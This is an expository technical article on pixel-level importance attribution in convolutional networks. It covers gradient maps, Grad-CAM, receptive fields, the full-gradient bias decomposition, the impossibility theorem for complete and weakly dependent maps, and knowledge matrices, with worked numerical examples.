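# Pixel-level importance attribution in convolutional networks using several layers

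## Pixel importance and what each layer of a convolutional network can see

An attribution method scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. The scores form a map the same size as the image, usually shown as a heatmap. A saliency map has only non-negative values, while an attribution map can also have negative ones, which separate evidence against the class from evidence for it. Researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier relied on the object or on something that often appears with it. For example, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

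Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Early layers keep the fine grid of the image but respond to small patterns, such as edges, that occur in objects of every class. Late layers respond to object parts, but on a grid so coarse that each cell covers hundreds of pixels. An importance map made from a single layer has the limits of that layer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proposed a map that draws on every convolutional layer, and other groups have since published many ways of combining layers, the latest in 2025 and 2026.

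### The convolutional classifier

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over these grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds its bias, a constant. The results form a grid called a feature map, or channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. A filter uses the same weights and the same bias at every position of its feature map.

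A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows the convolution and replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of cells (2 by 2, for example), and average pooling takes the mean. Many networks also contain batch normalization, which during training rescales each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages instead, so it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Part of the added constant comes from the stored averages rather than from a bias parameter, so that part counts as an implicit bias.

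The last layers turn the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Most attribution methods explain the score rather than the probability, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using scores in a related task, generating an image that a network assigns strongly to one class.

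Wang and colleagues write the whole computation in one line, with weights $W$, biases $b$ and an activation function $\phi$, here the ReLU:

$$S(x) = W^m\phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

Convolution and average pooling fit this form because both are linear operations, which a matrix can represent. A ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero. As long as every ReLU stays in its current state and every max-pooling block selects the same input position, the network is a linear function, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. A large enough change to the image changes some of these states or selections, and a different linear function then applies. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one slope $w$ and one constant $b$ for each region of possible images.

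### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a linear score leaves room for two meanings of "important". Take

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b.$$

The sensitivity of $S$ to the first input is $w_1$, the change in the score per unit of change in $x_1$. The contribution of the first input is $w_1x_1$, the amount it adds to the score at its current value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that grow over ten years into a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An investor with one more dollar should put it in the second. But if the investor began with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for only 10,000. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution,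 and both rankings are correct.

Researchers call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution". The word "global" is confusing here, since both describe a single input rather than an average over a dataset. A contribution requires a point of comparison, which here is zero, because $w_1x_1$ is the drop in the score when $x_1$ goes to zero. For an image, zero may mean black, or the average colour of the training images if the network subtracts that average first.

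Neither measure includes the constant $b$. This hardly matters in a linear model, but every filter in a deep network has a bias, and the full-gradient decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret gives those biases their own terms. Srinivas and Fleuret also maintain that the two notions almost always identify different sets of features in practical networks.

### Two maps at the level of the pixels

The input-gradient measures sensitivity. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, but close to a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the score:

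$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

In a ReLU network the approximation is exact for as long as the image stays inside one linear region. One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all pixels. Each pixel has three of them, one per colour channel $h$, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_h \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijh}}\right|$$

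The map has the full resolution of the image, and its high values tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used it in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, in which programs draw a box around the object. They suspected that the map would mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour segmentation to extend the marked area to the rest. Their top-5 error was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which learned from annotated boxes.

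The gradient map has three weaknesses. It looks grainy because neighbouring pixels often receive very different values, partly because derivatives pass backward only through active ReLUs and the largest input in each max-pooling block. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so evidence against the class looks the same as evidence for it. The map also depends little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report that pixel-level gradient maps of a photograph with a cat and a dog are almost identical for the two animals. Their illustration uses guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU.

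Gradient times input estimates contribution instead. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, multiply each derivative by the value of the input itself:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a signed, first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if $x_i$ went to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older method that passes the score back from layer to layer in proportion to each unit's input. Its basic form gives the same values when all the activation functions are ReLUs.

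Gradient-times-input maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of that sharpness may be unrelated to the network. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the input as a filter that is independent of the model, and Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself. If black is encoded as zero, a black pixel always receives zero importance, even when the network depends on it being black.

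Inactive ReLUs cause a harder problem. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. Setting both to −1 switches off a ReLU and lowers the output to 0.1. The inputs caused the drop, yet both derivatives are now zero, and so are both attributions. They also trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and gradient times input missed GATA, possibly because of the same weakness. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods also often get the sign wrong on photographs, mispredicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score from Inception V3, a large image classifier.

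### How much of the image a unit can cover

Both maps attach importance to pixels one at a time. A unit deeper in the network responds to a whole patch of them, and the size of that patch, the unit's receptive field, follows from the architecture alone. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive it for a layer with filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the number of cells the filter moves at each step. Read from the image upward, their result is

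$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,J_{l-1}, \qquad J_l = s_l\,J_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = J_0 = 1.$$

$R_l$ is the width in pixels of the receptive field of a unit in layer $l$, and $J_l$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units of that layer. A unit in layer $l$ takes input from $k_l$ adjacent units in the layer below, which are spaced $J_{l-1}$ pixels apart, so its receptive field is $(k_l-1)J_{l-1}$ pixels wider than theirs.

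The standard test case in this literature is VGG-16, a network from Oxford with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. Every filter is 3 cells wide and moves one cell at a time, and a 2 by 2 max pooling with stride 2 follows each block. A unit in the first layer covers a region 3 pixels wide, and a unit in conv1_2, the second convolutional layer of the first block, covers 3 + 2 = 5. Pooling adds one pixel, for 6, and doubles the distance between units to 2 pixels, so each convolution in the second block adds 4 pixels, giving 10 at conv2_1 and 14 at conv2_2. The widths for later layers can be calculated in the same way.

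| Last layer of each block | Distance between units (pixels) | Grid for a 224-pixel image | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 1 | 224 × 224 | 5 |
| conv2_2 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 14 |
| conv3_3 | 4 | 56 × 56 | 40 |
| conv4_3 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 92 |
| conv5_3 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 |

The final pooling step brings the width to 212 pixels, the value that Araujo and colleagues list for the network.

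A unit at conv1_2 can respond to an edge or a spot of colour, but its 5 by 5 pixel input is too small to contain an ear. A unit in the middle of conv5_3 can draw on about three quarters of the image's area. Most of this growth comes from pooling, since thirteen 3-wide convolutions without it would cover a region only 27 pixels across. Pooling therefore lets a unit take in a whole object, but it also reduces the grid from 50,176 positions to 196.

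These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence on a unit using the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. This region is smaller than the full field because pixels near the centre have more paths to the output than pixels near the edge. For example, if two 3-wide filters are stacked in one dimension and all weights equal one, the five input pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine paths and a corner pixel has one.

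As the stack gets deeper, this pattern approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers with equal weights and filter width $k$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. This grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the depth, so the effective field's share of the theoretical width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The derivation covers linear networks with stride 1, and extending it to random weights and ReLUs requires independence assumptions that real networks violate. In simulations, the share still fell as depth to the power −0.43, close to the predicted −0.5.

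Training widens the effective field, but not enough to fill the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections around its layers, to label the parts of street scenes. Its top units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, when it covered about 7 percent of the theoretical area. The proportion may well differ in VGG-16, which has pooling but no shortcuts, because shortcut connections narrow the effective field and subsampling widens it.

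The concentration at the centre helps attribution. To show a 14 by 14 map on top of a photograph, a program enlarges the map, which places each cell's value around the middle of that cell's receptive field. If all 196 pixels counted equally, this placement would mean very little. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" for the full region that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

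### Grad-CAM and the case for several layers

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, builds its map at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because they expected the best compromise there between information about the class and information about position, which the fully connected layers that follow discard. The method first computes a weight for each feature map $A^k$ by averaging the derivative of the class score over all $Z$ positions:

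$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The result resembles gradient times input applied at a hidden layer, except that every position in a channel shares one averaged gradient. In networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages directly into the class score, the weights equal those of the last layer up to a constant factor, so the map splits the score among positions. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between the final feature maps and the class score, so the map's weights are only a linear approximation. The final ReLU restricts the map to evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the map sometimes covered more than the class in question, and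 localization got worse.

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, which bilinear interpolation enlarges to the size of the image. The map distinguishes between classes, so in an image with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog. On ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn from the map had a top-1 localization error of 56.5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for boxes drawn from the same network's input-gradient. Both figures include the images that the network misclassified, about 30 percent of the total. Grad-CAM and saliency maps are still part of the basic curriculum, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), an AI-written set of course notes, gives each its own section.

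Grad-CAM maps lack detail. Each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can show where the cat is but not whether its stripes made the network answer "tiger cat" rather than another breed. Applying the same formula to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the maps separate the classes much less well, for reasons related to the averaging step.

Comparing examples by eye, Srinivas and Fleuret observed that input-gradient maps mark the outlines of objects more than their interiors, while Grad-CAM marks broad regions without clear outlines. Selvaraju and colleagues had already tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of map by multiplying an enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with one from guided backpropagation. For the tiger cat, the combined map highlighted the stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog.

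There is also an argument for using intermediate layers. A bicycle remains recognizable when any one pixel is missing, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, but much less so when a whole wheel is missing. The wheel's importance is therefore not the sum of its pixels' individual importance, and a more natural place to measure it is a unit whose receptive field is about the size of a wheel. An experiment by Ancona and colleagues also suggests that scale matters. They covered parts of an image with grey squares and recorded the effect on the output, and the resulting map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. Objects and their parts vary in size, so no single layer is likely to suit them all.

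A map that combines layers is not necessarily more accurate. Early layers respond to edges regardless of class, so adding them to a coarse map could make it look sharper without making it reflect the network's behavior more faithfully. People can't reliably judge this by eye because they tend to prefer maps that match their own idea of what is important, as Ancona and colleagues warn.

### Four tests of a map

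Researchers mostly rely on four tests of importance maps, including pixel perturbation and remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Pixel perturbation blacks out a fixed share of the pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how much the class score changes. Removing the top-ranked pixels should change the score a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should change it little. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and trains a new classifier on what is left. The lower the new classifier's accuracy, the better the map identified the pixels that carry information about the class.

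The pointing game takes the highest point of the map for a given class and counts a hit if that point falls on an annotated object of that class. The score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. Parameter randomization replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the new map looks much like the old one, the map cannot reflect what the network learned.

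## Splitting a network's output into input and bias terms

Inside one linear region, a ReLU network's class score is $S(x) = w^\top x + c$, and gradient times input leaves out the constant $c$. How much each filter's bias contributes to $c$ can depend on which ReLUs are active, so $c$ differs from region to region. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient decomposition divides $c$ exactly among the individual biases. They credit earlier papers with noticing that biases could make gradient attributions add up to the score, but none of those papers built an attribution method on the idea. Wang and colleagues count methods that use bias terms as one of four families of gradient-based attribution.

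### Networks without biases

The derivation starts from a scaling property. For any $k \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Pooling scales in the same way, and so does convolution without a bias. Multiplying every input value by $k$ therefore multiplies every activation by $k$, and the score as well:

$$S(kx) = k\,S(x).$$

Now let $k = 1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ very small. According to the scaling property, the score changes by $\epsilon S(x)$. According to a first-order Taylor expansion, it changes by $\epsilon\,\nabla_x S(x)^\top x$. These are the same change, so

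$$S(x) = \nabla_x S(x)^\top x = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a network without biases, gradient-times-input attributions add up exactly to the class score. The only possible exceptions are inputs on the boundary between two linear regions, where the gradient may not exist.

### Biases as extra inputs

A bias breaks the proportionality. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is 0 at $x=1$ and 1 at $x=2$, so doubling the input does not double the output. Srinivas and Fleuret restore the property by giving each bias $b_j$ its own extra input $u_j$, whose value is always 1, and replacing $b_j$ with $b_ju_j$. The output stays the same, but the biases now act as ordinary weights, and the enlarged network has none left. If the image and all the extra inputs grow by a factor $k$, so does the score. The formula for bias-free networks therefore applies to the enlarged set of inputs:

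$$S(x) = \nabla_x S^\top x + \sum_j u_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_j}.$$

Each $u_j$ affects the score only through the product $b_ju_j$, so the chain rule gives $\partial S/\partial u_j = b_j\,\partial S/\partial b_j$ at $u_j = 1$. Substituting this yields the full-gradient decomposition:

$$S(x) = \underbrace{\nabla_x S(x)^\top x}_{\text{input term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}}_{\text{bias-gradients}}$$

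Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, reach the same formula without the scaling argument. They write each ReLU layer as a diagonal matrix $D^l$ of zeros and ones, which switches off the inactive units. For the current image the network is then a chain of matrix products, and multiplying it out gives

$$S(x) = W^mD^{m-1}\cdots D^1W^1x \;+\; b^m + \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} W^mD^{m-1}\cdots W^{l+1}D^l\,b^l.$$

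The product of the matrices in front of $x$ is the input-gradient, and the product of those in front of $b^l$ gives the derivatives of the score with respect to the biases of layer $l$. A bias passes only through the weights and ReLUs after it, so each layer has its own group of terms. Ruiz and colleagues use the formula in a method that separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

In a convolutional layer, the bias terms also have positions. A filter adds the same bias $b$ at every position $(i,j)$ of its feature map, so the derivative of the score with respect to $b$ is a sum over those positions. The filter's bias term therefore splits into a grid of terms, $b\,\partial S/\partial z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is the value before the ReLU. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 biases, which produce about 13.5 million terms for a 224×224 image, compared with 150,528 input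 terms. FullGrad turns these grids into a saliency map.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2+2),$$
$$S = 3h_1 - h_2 + 0.5.$$

At $(1,1)$ both hidden units equal 2, so the score is $6 - 2 + 0.5 = 4.5$. The score's derivative is $3\cdot1 - (-1) = 4$ with respect to $x_1$ and $3\cdot2 - 1 = 5$ with respect to $x_2$. The input term is therefore $4 + 5 = 9$.

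The bias of $h_1$ is −1 and reaches the score through a weight of 3, so it contributes −3. The bias of $h_2$ is 2 and reaches it through a weight of −1, so it contributes −2. With the output bias of 0.5, the bias terms sum to −4.5. The input terms sum to 9, so the score is $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$. Gradient times input alone would have attributed twice the actual score to the two inputs.

The same calculation at two other points shows how the terms change:

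| Term | At (1, 1) | At (2, 1) | At (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\,\partial S/\partial x_1$ | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| $x_2\,\partial S/\partial x_2$ | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bias of $h_1$ | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Bias of $h_2$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 4.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 |

Both hidden units are active at $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. These points lie in the same linear region, so their bias terms are identical. At $(4,1)$, the unit $h_2$ is inactive, so its bias contributes nothing.

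A bias-gradient is one term in the local linear formula, and it can differ from the effect of deleting the bias. At $(2,1)$ the bias-gradient for $h_2$ is −2, but setting that bias to zero raises the score by only 1, because the unit switches off before the bias reaches zero.

The split also depends on where zero lies on the input scale. Suppose preprocessing adds 1 to both inputs, and the hidden biases become −4 and 2 to compensate. The activations and the score at the original point stay the same, but the input term is now $2\cdot4 + 2\cdot5 = 18$, and the bias terms sum to −13.5. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, therefore applies the formula to the preprocessed pixel values that the network receives.

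*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods whose attributions add up to a target, notes that the target here is the score $S(x)$ itself. Methods with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, instead explain the difference $S(x) - S(x_0)$. The taxonomy writes the decomposition as one attribution per pixel, adding the bias contribution of every layer to that pixel's gradient times input. Taken literally, this formula counts the biases once for every pixel. The attributions add up to $S(x)$ only if the bias contribution is divided among the pixels, and the identity does not determine how to divide it.

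### Constants that are not bias parameters

The identity holds only if the sum includes every constant in the network, and some constants are not bias parameters. After training, batch normalization transforms a channel's value $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. Multiplying this out gives a slope of $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ and an offset of

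$$\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

Only $\beta$ is a bias parameter, and the rest of the offset is an implicit bias. With $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 2$, $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the offset is −0.9, so counting only $\beta$ would give the wrong sign. If the preceding convolution has its own bias, the slope multiplies that bias too.

Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases in practical networks are often much larger than explicit ones. A program can handle them by merging the normalization into the preceding convolution, as Ruiz and colleagues describe, so that the merged layer's bias contains the whole offset. The shortcut connections in a ResNet need no such correction because they add a layer's input to its output without introducing a constant.

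Activation functions other than the ReLU can also leave a constant behind. Near a given value $z$, the tangent line approximates a smooth activation $\phi$, and the implicit bias is the point where this line meets the vertical axis:

$$b_\phi = \phi(z) - \phi'(z)\,z.$$

The implicit bias of a ReLU is zero because both of its linear pieces lie on lines through the origin. A sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, equals 0.881 at $z = 2$ and has a slope of 0.105 there. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 0.210 of the output, and the implicit bias is the remaining 0.671.

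Adding these terms makes the decomposition exact for any differentiable activation, but the result is less meaningful than for a ReLU network. $b_\phi$ changes with the input, unlike an offset from batch normalization, which is the same for every image. The decomposition is also exact by definition, since Srinivas and Fleuret count anything the input-gradient does not account for as an implicit bias.

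### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret use the decomposition to avoid a conflict between sensitivity and contribution. They express each notion as a minimal requirement on a map $A(x)$ with one entry for each of the $D$ input values. Let the score be piecewise linear, with $S(x) = w_r^\top x + c_r$ in an open, connected region $U_r$.

**Weak dependence** concerns sensitivity. Within $U_r$, the map must not change with $x$, and it may depend only on $w_r$ and $c_r$.

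**Completeness** concerns contribution. There must be a function $\varphi$, the same for all networks and all inputs, that recovers the score from the map and the input:

$$\varphi\big(A(x),\,x\big) = S(x).$$

In a version with a baseline $x_0$, the function also receives $x_0$ and its map, and it must recover $S(x) - S(x_0)$.

Wang and colleagues give the more common definition of completeness, under which the attributions must add up to $S(x)$ or to $S(x) - S(x_0)$. Any map that meets this definition also meets the broader one, with $\varphi$ taken to be addition.

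The input-gradient has weak dependence, since it equals $w_r$ throughout the region, but it is not complete because it omits $c_r$. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the image, is complete but can change within a region. In a network with biases, gradient times input generally has neither property.

If completeness means that the attributions add up to the score, then wherever the map is constant within a region, the score must also be constant there. Completeness and a constant map are therefore incompatible in any region where the score varies with the image. The same argument applies with a fixed baseline, because subtracting $S(x_0)$ only shifts the sum by a constant.

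The broader definition avoids this objection because $\varphi$ can use the input as well as the map. In a bias-free network, the input-gradient then satisfies both requirements, with $\varphi(A,x) = A^\top x$. When the network has biases, full-gradients satisfy completeness in the same way, with $\varphi$ multiplying the input-gradient by $x$ and adding the bias terms. However, full-gradients are much larger than a map because they contain a number for every bias as well as every input value.

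### The proof that no map has both properties

The impossibility theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret says that, in general, no map with $D$ values is both complete and weakly dependent, even under the broad definition. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider all piecewise-linear functions with the same regions. In region $U_r$ each has $D+1$ parameters, the $D$ slopes in $w_r$ and the constant $c_r$. By weak dependence, the map in that region is a function of these parameters alone.
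2. The map has only $D$ values. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different parameter settings, $(w,c)$ and $(w',c')$, must produce the same map.
3. By completeness, $\varphi$ returns the right score for both functions. It receives the same map and the same input in each case, so $w^\top x + c = w'^\top x + c'$ for every $x$ in the region. Two linear formulas that agree throughout an open region have the same slopes and constant, which contradicts step 2.

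Step 2 doesn't follow from the number of dimensions alone, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to store two numbers. If a network with one input has a slope of 0.123… and a constant of 0.456…, a map could take the value 0.142536…, which alternates their digits. A suitable $\varphi$ would separate the digits and compute the score. Rescaling extends this to numbers of any size, and with more inputs the first map value can hold both $w_1$ and $c$. Such a map would be complete and weakly dependent but useless as a picture.

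The published proof therefore needs a further assumption, and it is enough to assume that the map varies continuously with $w$ and $c$. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that a continuous function from the surface of a ball in $D+1$ dimensions to $D$ dimensions must take the same value at some pair of opposite points, and these points give the two parameter settings for step 2. The assumption is mild, because a map that jumped after tiny changes to the weights would explain very little.

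The proof for maps with a baseline compares two functions whose maps agree at both the image and the baseline. If the image and baseline lie in the same region, the constants cancel, and the input-gradient is enough to recover $S(x) - S(x_0) = w^\top(x-x_0)$. If they lie in different regions $r$ and $s$, completeness would also require $c_r - c_r' = c_s - c_s'$, which need not hold. The proof treats the parameters of different regions as independent here, but neighbouring pieces of a real ReLU network have to meet at their boundary, so the argument carries over less directly.

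### Integrated gradients inside one linear region

To illustrate the conflict, Srinivas and Fleuret apply integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ to a piecewise linear function. The output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do, and zero otherwise.

Consider a point $(t,t)$ with $t > 1$. The path from the baseline has a gradient of $(1,3)$ until it reaches $(1,1)$, and $(3,1)$ after that. The attributions are therefore $1 + 3(t-1)$ for $x_1$ and $3 + (t-1)$ for $x_2$:

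| Point | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | 16 |

All three points lie in the same linear region, where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ higher at the nearest point, both equally at the middle point, and $x_1$ higher at the farthest.

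No ReLU network computes this function, because it is discontinuous. At $(1, 0.5)$ its value is 2.5, and immediately to the right it drops to zero. The diagonal path avoids these jumps by passing through $(1,1)$, where both formulas give 4. On other paths even completeness fails. At $(3,2)$, for example, the attributions of 5.5 and 3 add up to 8.5, but the output is 11.

A continuous function can show the same reversal. Take the small ReLU network

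$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Integrated gradients gives $(3,4)$ at $(2,2)$ and $(9,8)$ at $(4,4)$, although the gradient at both points is $(3,2)$. The full-gradient decomposition explains the difference. At both points it has input terms of $3x_1$ and $2x_2$ and a bias term of −3. Integrated gradients subtracts the 3 from the attribution of $x_1$, and this is a smaller fraction of $3x_1$ as $x_1$ grows.

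*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that, for sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. In the small network above, the remainder is −3.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the attributions at $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(2,2)$ counterintuitive because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$. But integrated gradients measures contribution relative to the baseline, and in the continuous example at $(2,2)$, $x_2$ raised the score by 4 and $x_1$ by only 3. The examples show that contribution and sensitivity can disagree within a region, as they did for the two investments, but not that integrated gradients measured contribution wrongly.

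### Saturation

Integrated gradients handles saturation, where the score has stopped responding to an input, better than gradient times input does. The standard example is $S(x) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $a = b = 1$. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input assigns 0 to $x$, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns it the full score of 1.

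Srinivas and Fleuret object that this answer depends on the baseline. It would be 2 with a baseline of −1, and 0 with a baseline of 1. The full-gradient decomposition needs no baseline and assigns 1 to the bias $a$ and 0 to $b$. This attribution is complete, but it identifies only the term that now supplies the score, $a$, and gives no credit to $x$ for switching off the ReLU that had cancelled $a$.

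The split also changes abruptly at $x = 1$. Just below that point, the input contributes almost 1, $a$ contributes 1 and $b$ contributes −1. Just above it, only $a$ contributes, even though the score has barely changed. The method doesn't require choosing a baseline, but its input term still depends on where zero lies on the input scale.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) says that integrated gradients satisfies completeness and reduces the saturation problem, but uses gradient times input for its pixel-level pictures because integration requires more computation.

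The bias terms also reflect changes that the input-gradient does not. In $S = w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0x+b_0) + b_1$, changing $b_1$ changes the score but not the input-gradient. An input-gradient map therefore fails the parameter-randomization test if only $b_1$ is randomized. The full-gradient terms add up to the score, so at least one of them must change whenever the score does.

### Knowledge matrices

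Armenta (2026) derives the same identity from a theory that represents a network as a directed graph, with a neuron at each vertex and a weight on each arrow.

 

For an image with $d$ input values and a network with $C$ classes, Armenta arranges the terms in a $C \times (d+1)$ knowledge matrix:

$$K(x) = \big[\,J(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(x)\;\big|\;c(x)\,\big]$$

Each row belongs to one class. For a ReLU network, $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of all the class scores, so the first $d$ columns contain gradient times input for each class. The last column holds the total of each class's bias terms, and every row adds up to the class score. If the worked example had a second class with the score $h_1 + h_2$, its matrix at $(1,1)$ would be

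$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 5 & -4.5\\ 0 & 3 & 1\end{bmatrix},$$

with row sums of 4.5 and 4. Armenta claims no priority for the split itself, and attributes it to Srinivas and Fleuret among others.

The impossibility theorem does not cover this matrix, because even a single row has $d+1$ entries. Without the multiplication by $x$, the matrix $[J \mid c]$ is constant within each region, and together with $x$ it determines all the scores. It therefore satisfies both weak dependence and completeness in the broad sense. $K$ is complete but changes with $x$.

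For activations other than the ReLU, Armenta avoids implicit biases by replacing each unit's derivative with the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, the slope of the line from the origin to the unit's point on the activation curve. For the sigmoid at $z = 2$, this slope is 0.440, and $0.440 \times 2$ gives the whole output of 0.881, up to rounding. The rows still add up to the scores as long as no unit's input is exactly zero. But the ratio is not a derivative, and for a sigmoid it grows without limit near zero, from 5.25 at $z = 0.1$ to about 500,000 at $z = 10^{-6}$.

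The ratio and the derivative can differ even when the activation is piecewise linear. Hard-tanh, which clips its input to between −1 and 1, has a ratio of 0.5 and a derivative of 0 at $z = 2$. Armenta tested five activations in a small network on 200 random inputs. With hard-tanh, the matrix built from ratios differed from the true derivatives by as much as 7.8. With ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value, the two agreed up to rounding error. The row sums matched the scores for all five activations.

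Armenta also computed the matrix for a small ReLU network in three ways: by multiplying the masked weight matrices, by sending one test vector per column through the network with each ReLU's on/off state fixed, and by automatic differentiation. The results agreed up to rounding error, as did those of the last two methods on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 12,288 input values, 1,000 classes and random weights. Random weights suffice because the identity holds for any weights. A separate check on a three-layer sigmoid network confirmed the version with implicit biases.

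These checks are useful mainly for finding software errors. When dropout, which switches off random units during training, was left on in a trained AlexNet, the row sums differed from the scores by up to 0.9 times the largest score. The checks do not show whether the attributions identify important pixels, and Armenta does not claim they do.

Armenta proves that two ReLU networks that compute the same function near an image have the same knowledge matrix there, unless the image lies on a region boundary. Their separate bias-gradients can still differ. For positive $x$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1$ both equal $x+1$ and have the matrix $[x \mid 1]$, but the bias term belongs to the hidden layer in the first network and to the output layer in the second. A map that places bias terms by layer and position therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function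 it computes.

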